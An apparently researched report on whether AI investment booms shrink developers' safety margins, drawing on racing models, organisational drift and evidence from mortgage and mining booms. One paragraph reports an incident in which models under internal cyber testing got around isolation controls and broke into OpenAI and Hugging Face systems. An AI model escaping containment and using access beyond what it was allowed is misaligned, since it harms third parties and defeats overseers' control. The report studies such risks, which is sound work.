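# Shrinking safety margins during AI booms and how to detect them

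## What a safety margin is, and what makes this a boom

The safety margin of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how much the assurance behind its deployment exceeds the minimum needed for acceptable safety. Assurance comes from test results, filters that block dangerous requests, and the means to switch a model off. Companies do much of the work to provide this assurance in the weeks before a release, when delay is most expensive.

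A company has a new language model ready to sell, but its testers have not finished checking how much the model could help with a cyberattack, and they want to repeat one test because the result looked odd. A rival has just released a comparable model, and the company needs revenue from its own to pay for computing power it has contracted to buy. It can sell the model now, sell it to a few customers, or wait. Does an investment boom lead companies in this position to sell after less testing, and could an auditor, a regulator or a customer tell from outside? The *developer*, the organisation that builds and releases the model, makes this choice first. An *adopter*, such as a bank or hospital that uses the model, makes a similar choice when it decides how much to check beforehand.

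### Strength, load and requirement

A beam that breaks at 10 tonnes and carries 4 has a safety factor of 2.5 and a safety margin of 6 tonnes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applied both measures to machine learning. Suppose R(h, θ) is the risk of using model h under conditions θ, which may differ from those in the training data, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk achievable under the same conditions. A designer can keep the worst-case ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) small, which corresponds to using a safety factor, or keep the worst-case difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) small, which corresponds to using a safety margin.

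Neither number is much use to an overseer without a requirement to compare it with. Suppose the building code requires a safety factor of 2. The beam then has to hold 8 tonnes, and it has 2 to spare. If the load rises from 4 tonnes to 5, the requirement becomes 10 and the spare strength is gone, although the beam hasn't changed. AI developers lose margin in the same way if they run last year's tests on this year's model and the new model could do more damage.

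Aviation regulators express such requirements as numbers. Under the US airworthiness rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, a structure's ultimate load is normally its limit load multiplied by 1.5. If a critical design value is uncertain, another of these rules requires the applicant to determine a special factor of safety for that part. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue more generally that safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

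AI has many such dangers, and unlike a beam, an AI system has no known breaking load. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the discovery of new capabilities after deployment among the features that disrupt traditional assurance. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear and aviation engineers write. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI treats such cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that aviation-level rigour is hard to reach, since each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

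The requirement is also loosely defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating an acceptable level of risk. Many also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline they choose. If that baseline is whatever rivals already sell, each release can seem to add little risk while the total climbs. Nobody can therefore measure an AI safety margin in a unit like tonnes, but an observer can track its parts and see whether each is rising or falling.

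### Five kinds of margin

The *time margin* is the number of days available for testing minus the number the tests need. For an outside tester, the days available are the *access window*, the period in which the developer lets it test a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports windows of about a week for two of Anthropic's Claude models, compared with a European benchmark of 20 business days. The number of days needed can also change. A tester who has automated last year's manual work may finish it in a third of the time, so a shorter window need not reduce the margin.

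The *coverage margin* concerns which risks testers examined, and how deeply, compared with what the deployment calls for. A long test of one risk can leave others unexamined. Some of this testing is *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes multiplying each red-team hour by a weight for the tester's independence and another for access, then adding up the results. Full access to a model's internals counts 1.0, while being able only to send prompts and read answers counts 0.2. A hundred hours by a wholly independent team would therefore score 100 with full access and 20 with prompt-only access. Mehta presents the weights as placeholders and would also discount hours spent repeating work that other testers have exhausted. Even with provisional weights, the example shows how the reported number of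 testing hours could stay the same while their weighted value fell by four fifths.

*Testing headroom* is the part of the safety margin that comes from testing. It consists mostly of time and coverage, but it also depends on having tests hard enough to show a model's limits, because a test that every model passes can't show where those limits are.

The *capability margin* is the distance between what a model can do and the point at which it becomes dangerous. Each developer sets that point differently in its *safety framework*, a written policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording on cyberattacks in three frameworks. Google DeepMind defined its threshold by how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI defined its "High" level by what the model could do, such as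 automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not DeepMind's, so a reported capability margin means little unless the reader knows which developer's threshold it uses.

The *safeguards margin* is the effort an attacker would need to defeat the protections, and hours of skilled work would be a natural unit for it. Mehta suggests a robustness score from 0 to 1 that rises as a model more consistently refuses, follows policy and restrains its use of tools under hostile prompts and long tasks. Consistency is somewhat different from effort, because a model might withstand a standard set of attacks and still be defeated by one expert in an afternoon.

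The last of the five, the *response margin*, is the ability to withdraw or contain a model once something goes wrong. OpenAI has a mechanism that stops the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Open-weight models have little response margin, because anyone can download their files and run them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers cannot revise their training-time decisions once the weights are public, and can trace the spreading copies only to a limited degree. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of release conditions as a number s, which multiplies the harm expected when the public can reach a model through the developer's own servers. This multiplier is below 1 for access restricted to trusted customers and can exceed 1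 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its protections.

These margins can move in opposite directions. A developer that tests a model for two months and then publishes the weights has widened its time margin but given up nearly all of its response margin. If a rival tests for a week and then gives fifty vetted customers access to a model on its own servers, it has a smaller time margin but keeps much more of its response margin. It is not obvious which developer has acted more safely.

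OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a real case. During internal cybersecurity tests, the company ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. This improved coverage but weakened the safeguards, leaving containment as the remaining protection. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an *incident*, an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks its limits. A *near miss* is an event in which it almost does. The incident happened before any release, so anyone measuring safety margins only from launch day would have missed it.

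### From training to adoption

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. An outsider needs a finer division, because the evidence passes from one party to another several times.

During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, versions of the model from particular points, and can test any of them. Testing an early checkpoint gives evaluators more time, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the released version is no longer close to the one the evaluators had. Long access to an early checkpoint may therefore be less useful than short access to the final model.

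The developer's own staff and systems often start using the model before release, which is called *internal deployment*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used this way before their public release. Mehta counts internal deployment among the least governed stages because most product rules apply only at external release, even though it often involves the most capable versions. The European Union's AI Act places some duties on developers during development, but it largely doesn't cover tools that a company never intends to sell.

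Meanwhile, the model goes through *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. The developer runs most of them, and *external evaluators* such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute run some. Managers then decide whether to release the model, and the developer usually publishes a *system card*, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives examples of what more an auditor with full access could request, such as saved checkpoints, unredacted red-team reports, and records of when the safety framework halted or changed a decision. Those records would be the most direct evidence that testing affects release dates, but outsiders seldom see them.

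Adopters come last, and they may test the model again on their own data or rely on the system card. Few have reason to publish which they did.

| Margin | What an outsider can see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Access windows, where the system card or the evaluator gives dates | The date the final checkpoint was ready; the days testers asked for |
| Coverage | Risk areas and methods in the system card | Tests that staff dropped or left unfinished |
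| Capability | Published scores; thresholds in the safety framework | Results of proprietary tests; abilities of unreleased models |
| Safeguards | Outsiders' attacks on the released model | Failure rates before release |
| Response | Form of release; public withdrawals | Time needed to notice a problem and act on it |

### Dating the boom

A *boom* is a period in which investment, valuations and borrowing in a sector rise far faster than before because people expect future profits. Many new firms often enter the sector too. All four signs are measurable, and three are clearly present for AI in late 2026.

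The start of the boom is easiest to date from investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) compares American spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment in them, with its trend from 2015 to 2022. Spending began to exceed that trend in mid-2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was above it by 1.3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Total spending had by then reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) tracks capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. In 2020 the five companies together spent about $97 billion. By 2025 their total had passed $400 billion, and the projection for 2026 is above $800 billion. That would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

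Furman estimates a much smaller effect on the wider economy. In his simulation, the buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Together with the rise in share prices, it had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Developers could still be under pressure, since particular companies can face very large bills even when the effect on national output is small.

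Anthropic's figures are public because the company sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026) reported that its leases and other deals also committed it to $900 billion of future spending on infrastructure and computing power, with $70 billion of that due within twelve months. Valuations have risen at other companies too. Furman finds that seven firms account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

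The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) would more than double their AI-related bond issuance that year, to over $305 billion. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

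The evidence of a boom is weakest on new entrants. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes American model development as concentrated in a handful of companies. Open models, many of them Chinese, have been gaining ground, but fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI in March 2026 used one. The money in this boom has gone to a few developers, so most of what can be observed comes from the decisions of perhaps half a dozen management teams.

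By the investment figures, the boom began in mid-2024 and was still running at the end of November 2026, even after a week in which companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Valuations started to rise earlier, so a comparison of testing before and after the boom should divide the two periods at mid-2024 and treat roughly the eighteen months before that as belonging clearly to neither.

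### Money and capability

An investment boom is a surge of capital into AI. A burst of capability is a period in which models improve faster than before, and it could in principle come from a cheap discovery without an investment boom. Mehta distinguishes between the two, and his proposed safety buffers would tighten when capabilities surge, whatever the economy is doing, much as banks must hold more capital when credit grows too fast.

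The surge in AI spending and rapid gains in capability are now happening together. Carollo and colleagues describe benchmark results that have improved steadily, and by some measures at an accelerating rate, in the same years that spending surged. The Bank of England's November report covers the growth in AI financing alongside advances in AI agents and recent failures to control them. The spending also produces some of the gains in capability, since developers use the money to buy computing power for research and training. When an access window shrinks in 2026, the cause may be that investors wanted revenue sooner or that the next model arrived before evaluators were ready, and the length of the window alone is not enough to tell which.

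## Why a boom might shrink margins, and why it might widen them

There are at least four ways investors' money could lead developers to test less, and at least four ways it could lead them to test more. Each implies a pattern in release dates, staffing or published documents, and an outsider could check whether that pattern exists.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival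 is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability largely decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about a point. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting as long as s is above 0.5. When both teams reach s = 0.5, neither can do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. The general solution is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

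Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
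| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, and giving capability more weight always lowers it. Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival has reason to hurry. A boom could change all of these factors. It can fund new teams, make losing more painful by enlarging the prize, and produce benchmark results that show each developer where it stands. It could also raise µ, the weight on capability, if computing power comes to matter more than the few weeks a developer saves on testing. New teams probably matter least, since the current boom has mostly funded existing developers.

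The model has a single race with one finish, but real developers release a new AI system every few months and can make agreements between releases. Ord's unpublished paper *AI races* argues that a race to very low safety is unlikely because all the parties have better options, such as agreeing to publish their safety research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a lab to hurry. A lab that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, since a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' value too. It also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from one third to 55 percent.

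A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. A rule that binds all three labs would justify delay whenever a month cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. The racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the binding rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6 percent.

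Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the racing threshold falls to 1.7 percent a month. The model therefore can't measure how dangerous the present race is. It also holds safety effort fixed, so it is relevant to testing only indirectly. Faster research brings the next AI model sooner, which leaves fewer days to test each one.

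The two models also differ on openness. In the 2013 model, more knowledge of who is ahead never lowers the risk below its no-information level. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead. Publishing a benchmark score shows who is ahead without sharing the findings, and this kind of openness is much more common.

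People seem to take more risks after a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback. Across 338 participants, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 1.8, other things being equal. This finding was exploratory, made after the data failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The result in the title is weaker, because the link between being ahead and making fewer Unsafe choices was statistically significant only when the regression also included each person's first-round choice.

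If racing shortens testing at AI companies, the time between a model's final checkpoint and its release should fall in the weeks after a rival's launch, and fall most at developers that are behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that developers often cut planned evaluations short when competitors announce breakthroughs, a claim release dates could refute.

### Drift

A developer's safety margin can also shrink without competitors. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers cut costs to avoid economic failure, and staff save effort to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People try small variations every day and keep the ones that save time, so they approach that boundary without anyone deciding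 to.

Layers of protection hide this movement, because breaching one layer usually has no visible effect. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, separate groups in and around the shipping company made decisions about cargo loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking procedures, and nobody saw how those decisions combined. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if one team trims a test because it expects the filters to catch whatever the test misses, while another team loosens the filters because the model has passed its tests.

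Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could hold the work back from the boundary, but only while the pressure from them continued. He also warned that people adapt to an extra margin by using it up. A boom brings in cash, which moves a company away from economic failure and should ease the pressure to cut costs, but rapid growth also increases the workload.

Drift need not involve breaking rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a case of misconduct, because the official inquiry had described managers who violated rules to keep to the launch schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she found in NASA's records that the supposed violations followed the agency's own procedures. After a flight damaged the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the booster joints, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then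 analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

She traced it to three causes. Repeated decisions built up a shared belief that the damage was acceptable. Budget and schedule pressure made compromises between cost and safety routine for engineers as well as managers. The organisation's structure also kept the seriousness of the problem from anyone who might have intervened. Day-long arguments over thick packets of charts were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top review.

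An investigator who looks only for broken rules would miss drift, because the exceptions would be approved and documented. Drift should appear as a gradual loosening over successive releases, with no special connection to rivals' launches.

### Neglected risk

If each release of an advanced model carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, twenty releases in a row would still have about a 36 percent chance of causing none. A developer that took such a run as proof of safety would be badly wrong. Releases come faster in a boom, so a long run builds up sooner.

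*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a similar error among investors. An asset pays well during growth, less in a downturn and least in a recession. Investors who overlook the possibility of recession treat the downturn payment as the worst case, so they buy more supposedly safe claims on the asset than it could cover in a recession. The paper's main example is American mortgage securities in the 2000s, which looked safe because past default rates were low. By analogy, adopters who overlook one way a model can fail will trust its test results too much and deploy it more widely.

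In a later paper, *Neglected Risks: The Psychology of Financial Crises*, the same economists modelled how such beliefs change. In their model, a run of good news makes investors too confident. A few pieces of bad news don't change their beliefs, but enough bad news changes them abruptly.

Near misses may not correct the error sooner. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer after them. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Schneier quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people make riskier decisions when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

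In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman made the same complaint about NASA. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Reviewers often treated an earlier safe flight as a reason to accept the same risk again, which Feynman compared to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees with the comparison because the engineers analysed the damage each time, and their analysis helped convince them that the risk was acceptable. Finding a careful analysis in an AI developer's records therefore wouldn't rule out this mechanism.

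If neglect is shrinking margins, testing should fall most for dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. It should barely change after small incidents and increase sharply after a large one.

### Too few testers

A company can buy computing power faster than it can train people to test models. Suppose 20 testers each work 240 days a year and share 12 new models, which gives 400 tester-days per model. If the number of models doubles and the number of testers grows by a quarter, each model gets 250 tester-days, even though nobody has chosen to test less.

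A NASA booster manager blamed a version of this problem on the rising launch rate, telling Vaughan, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." Rasmussen saw the same lag across whole societies, with technology changing faster than management, and legislation and regulation changing even more slowly.

Booms also raise salaries at AI companies, which draws testers away from outside organisations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000. He expects that an evaluator who works beside the company's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them. Such moves don't necessarily reduce the total amount of testing, but they make more of it internal.

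Automation could remove the shortage. If software doubled what each tester could do, the 250 tester-days in the example would do as much work as 500 of the old ones, more than before the boom. The shortage argument therefore depends on the parts of testing that still need scarce people, such as designing new tests and interpreting odd results. A shortage should make external tests shorter or less thorough for all developers at about the same time, regardless of who is ahead, and the effect should be most severe when several launches coincide.

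### Money for safety, and more to lose

The same money can pay for safety researchers and for computing power to run tests, though it probably buys less safety than the amount suggests. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that quadrupling safety research's share of computing power produces only 1.5 times the learning. Labs in the model also respond to extra safety by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls substantially, from 75 to about 54 percent. If the extra money for safety is the dominant effect of a boom, we would expect developers to spend more tester-hours on each release after they raise money, even when safety's share of their budget falls.

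A richer company may also be more careful because it has more to lose. In the main version of Gan's model, the prize for winning is worth three times a lab's existing value. If the two are equal, racing labs cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. If the prize is worth nine times the existing value, they raise that share to the maximum of 95 percent. A boom could therefore widen safety margins if it adds more to what companies already have, or shrink them if it adds more to what companies expect from winning. High share prices at companies that do not yet make a profit suggest that it adds more to expected winnings.

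*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives another case in which waiting can benefit a lab. In its model, a lab can offer a new system to the people who defend computer networks before releasing it to the public, including attackers. The lab does best with some delay before the public release. This result depends on the lab counting the defenders' losses against its own payoff, and a boom increases what the lab loses with each day of delay.

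If having more to lose makes developers careful, those with large existing businesses should test comparable models longer before release than rivals with little revenue do.

### Scrutiny from customers and regulators

A boom brings a developer more customers, and some of them will ask for evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two teams that share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions moves faster, but if it is found out, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, its share against a careful rival rises from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the chance of a disaster, skipping them raises the team's expected benefit only if the probability of exposure is below 25 percent.

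Customers can punish a developer for shrinking its safety margin only if they notice, so the probability that they notice matters more than the number of customers. A buyer who asks for test records and knows how to read them raises that probability, but a million new users who rely on the developer's reputation may hardly change it.

Government attention has also increased during the boom. In late September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan concludes that its audits could lower risk by increasing safety effort but would not remove the incentive to speed up. If scrutiny works, testing is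 likely to expand first for the products and risks that knowledgeable buyers or officials can inspect, and to stay the same for those that no outsider can inspect.

### Competing on safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts people because of it, and pushes rivals to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

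Amodei accepts that commercial competition can also drive standards down. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. His evidence comes mainly from his own experience of recruitment, and he is not impartial, but outsiders can check whether and when rivals adopted the practices.

Karpf, replying in September 2026 to Amodei's essay on the same theme, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf's main objection is that companies should not police themselves. Amodei compared outside evaluators stationed inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that supervisors are in banks because governments require it. He expects voluntary monitors to end up like Arthur Andersen,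 the auditor that failed to check the energy company Enron.

The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, since Amodei's November essay calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing. Karpf complains that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic. The remaining dispute is whether a company will keep a practice that loses it sales when no law requires it. Gan's model suggests that one lab's example achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. However, the model leaves out recruits and customers who reward restraint, and Amodei's argument relies on them.

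Practices that delay a release, such as giving outside testers longer access, are the useful cases for deciding between Amodei and Karpf. If Amodei is right, rivals should copy these practices within months, without being legally required to, and keep them when competition intensifies. If rivals copy only practices that cause little delay, such as a new format for system cards, the evidence favours Karpf.

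### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several mechanisms can operate at once, and some would produce similar test and launch dates. If three developers launch models in the same month, racing and a shortage of outside testers would both shorten external tests. Internal tests help separate the two, because a race should shorten those as well. Drift and neglected risk both follow a run of successes, but neglect should mainly weaken checks for dangers that have not yet caused harm, while drift can loosen any check that takes time. A developer that tests longer after raising money may be doing so because it can now afford to or because it has more to lose. Comparing companies with similar cash but different existing revenue would help distinguish these two explanations.

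| Mechanism | Expected signature | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Shorter tests just after a rival's launch, especially at developers that are behind | Test length unrelated to rivals' launch dates |
| Drift | Gradual loosening over many releases, with approved exceptions | Criteria that stay fixed, or tighten as often as they loosen |
| Neglected risk | Less testing for dangers that have caused no disaster; a sudden increase after a large incident | Prompt, proportionate changes after near misses |
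| Too few testers | Shorter or thinner external tests across all developers, worst when launches coincide | Shorter tests at one developer only, or steady tester-days per model as releases multiply |
| Money for safety | More tester-hours per release after a developer raises funds | Tester-hours flat or falling while cash grows |
| More to lose | Longer tests at developers with large existing businesses | No difference between these and low-revenue rivals with comparable models |
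| Outside scrutiny | More testing where buyers or officials can inspect it | The same trend in inspected and uninspected areas |
| Competing on safety | Rivals voluntarily copy practices that cost release time, and keep them | Only cheap practices spread, or costly ones lapse under pressure |

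## What happened to safety in earlier booms

The law has long required mortgage lenders, mine operators and drug companies to file records, so economists can test much in those industries that nobody can yet test in AI. Only a few of their studies are about booms. The rest are about pressures that booms can bring but that also occur without them, such as deadlines, profit targets and cash shortages.

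### Lending standards in the mortgage boom

Between 2000 and 2006, subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak or short credit histories, grew from 9 to 20 percent of new American mortgages. In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) examined whether lenders became less careful as the market grew. They used more than 50 million loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas and mainly measured the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turn down. They compared each area with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes from year to year, incomes, unemployment, house prices and the number of competing lenders.

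Subprime denial rates fell more where applications grew faster. An increase of one standard deviation in the log of the number of applications lowered the denial rate by 4 percentage points, half the rate's own standard deviation. The same areas later had a sharper rise in late payments, so the extra approvals probably didn't come from better applicants. The link was strongest in large, fast-growing markets and absent where applications were falling.

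Lenders to prime borrowers, who have good credit histories, did not loosen in this way. Their denial rates rose with applications, although that result was no longer statistically significant after the economists adjusted for changes in who was applying. The theory behind the study attributes the difference to what banks know about applicants. A bank knows its own past customers but not those of other banks. In quiet times, many strangers who apply have already failed another bank's checks, so careful screening is profitable. In a boom, more of the strangers are new borrowers, so the average stranger is a better risk and screening is less profitable. This problem is smaller in the prime market because banks can check public credit histories. An AI adopter that skips its own tests because most models on the market have worked well so far is making a similar calculation.

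Competition also mattered. Established subprime lenders turned down fewer applicants as newcomers gained market share. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues suggest that cheaper funding gave the newcomers an advantage. The newcomers' interest costs were 2.7 percent of liabilities, compared with 2.9 percent for established lenders. These findings are some of the best evidence for the racing mechanism, though the AI boom has brought in few newcomers.

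The main weakness is that the data contain no credit scores. To compensate, the economists used nearly five million applications from 2000 to estimate how lenders treated different kinds of applicant. They then used the estimates to predict later denial rates and studied the prediction errors. The subprime result held. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), the journal version, is worded more cautiously and describes denial rates as "relatively lower" where demand grew faster. It adds that lenders there gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

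### Accidents in good times

Employers record more workplace accidents when business is good, a pattern that researchers had noticed by 1938. This may be because people work faster and firms hire more beginners. Another possible explanation, proposed in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006), is that workers are more willing to report injuries when other jobs are easy to find, because they have less to lose if their employer holds the report against them. Someone who strains his back but can carry on working might report the injury in a boom but not in a slump.

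A death is much harder to hide than a non-fatal accident, so Boone and van Ours compared the two in 16 countries, using 314 yearly observations from 1976 to 2001. The elasticity of non-fatal accidents with respect to unemployment was −0.32, so if unemployment rises from 5 to 6 percent, recorded non-fatal accidents fall by about 6 percent. The elasticity for deaths was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changes in working hours and employment did not explain the pattern, which was weaker in countries with generous unemployment benefits, where losing a job costs a worker less.

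Workers seem to have grounds to fear losing their jobs if they report an accident. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) used Austrian records that match workers to firms and found that people who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. It also found that workers were less likely to report a moderate accident when they thought dismissals were probable.

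Boone and van Ours conclude that the business cycle changes the reporting of accidents but not safety. Their comparison of fatal and nonfatal accidents doesn't fully support that conclusion, because deaths often have different causes from injuries such as strained backs, and deaths are rare. Belgium recorded 106 deaths among 115,000 accidents in 1990. A modest real change in danger could easily go undetected in numbers that small.

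Metal mining provides a cleaner test that is also closer to a boom. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared injuries at American mines with the world prices of 16 metals over three decades. A mine has little influence on the world price, so a price rise is like a small boom that the mine did not cause. When a metal's price rose by 1 percent, the mines that produced it increased their working hours by 0.33 percent in the following quarter. Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent.

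Government inspectors also found 0.13 percent more violations of safety and health rules after a 1 percent price rise, and 0.05 percent more violations that they judged negligent or wilful. Inspectors record these violations themselves, so changes in how workers report injuries can't explain the increases. The effects are modest. A 10 percent price rise would bring roughly 1.5 percent more injuries.

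Economic theory alone can't predict the direction. In the model that Charles and colleagues use, accidents A depend on output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. Training takes time away from production, so T falls as q rises. If the price p goes up, accidents change by

dA/dp = A_q · dq/dp + A_T · T′(q) · dq/dp + A_E · dE/dp

where A_q, A_T and A_E are the effects on accidents of a little more output, training or equipment. Extra output causes more accidents, and the training the mine gives up to produce it would have prevented some. A higher price also strengthens the mine's finances, so it can afford more safety equipment, which reduces accidents. In the data the temptation to produce outweighed the extra money.

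Extra money did make mines safer when it came without an added incentive to produce faster. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the parent company had more cash to share, but the mine itself had no new reason to speed up, and its injuries fell.

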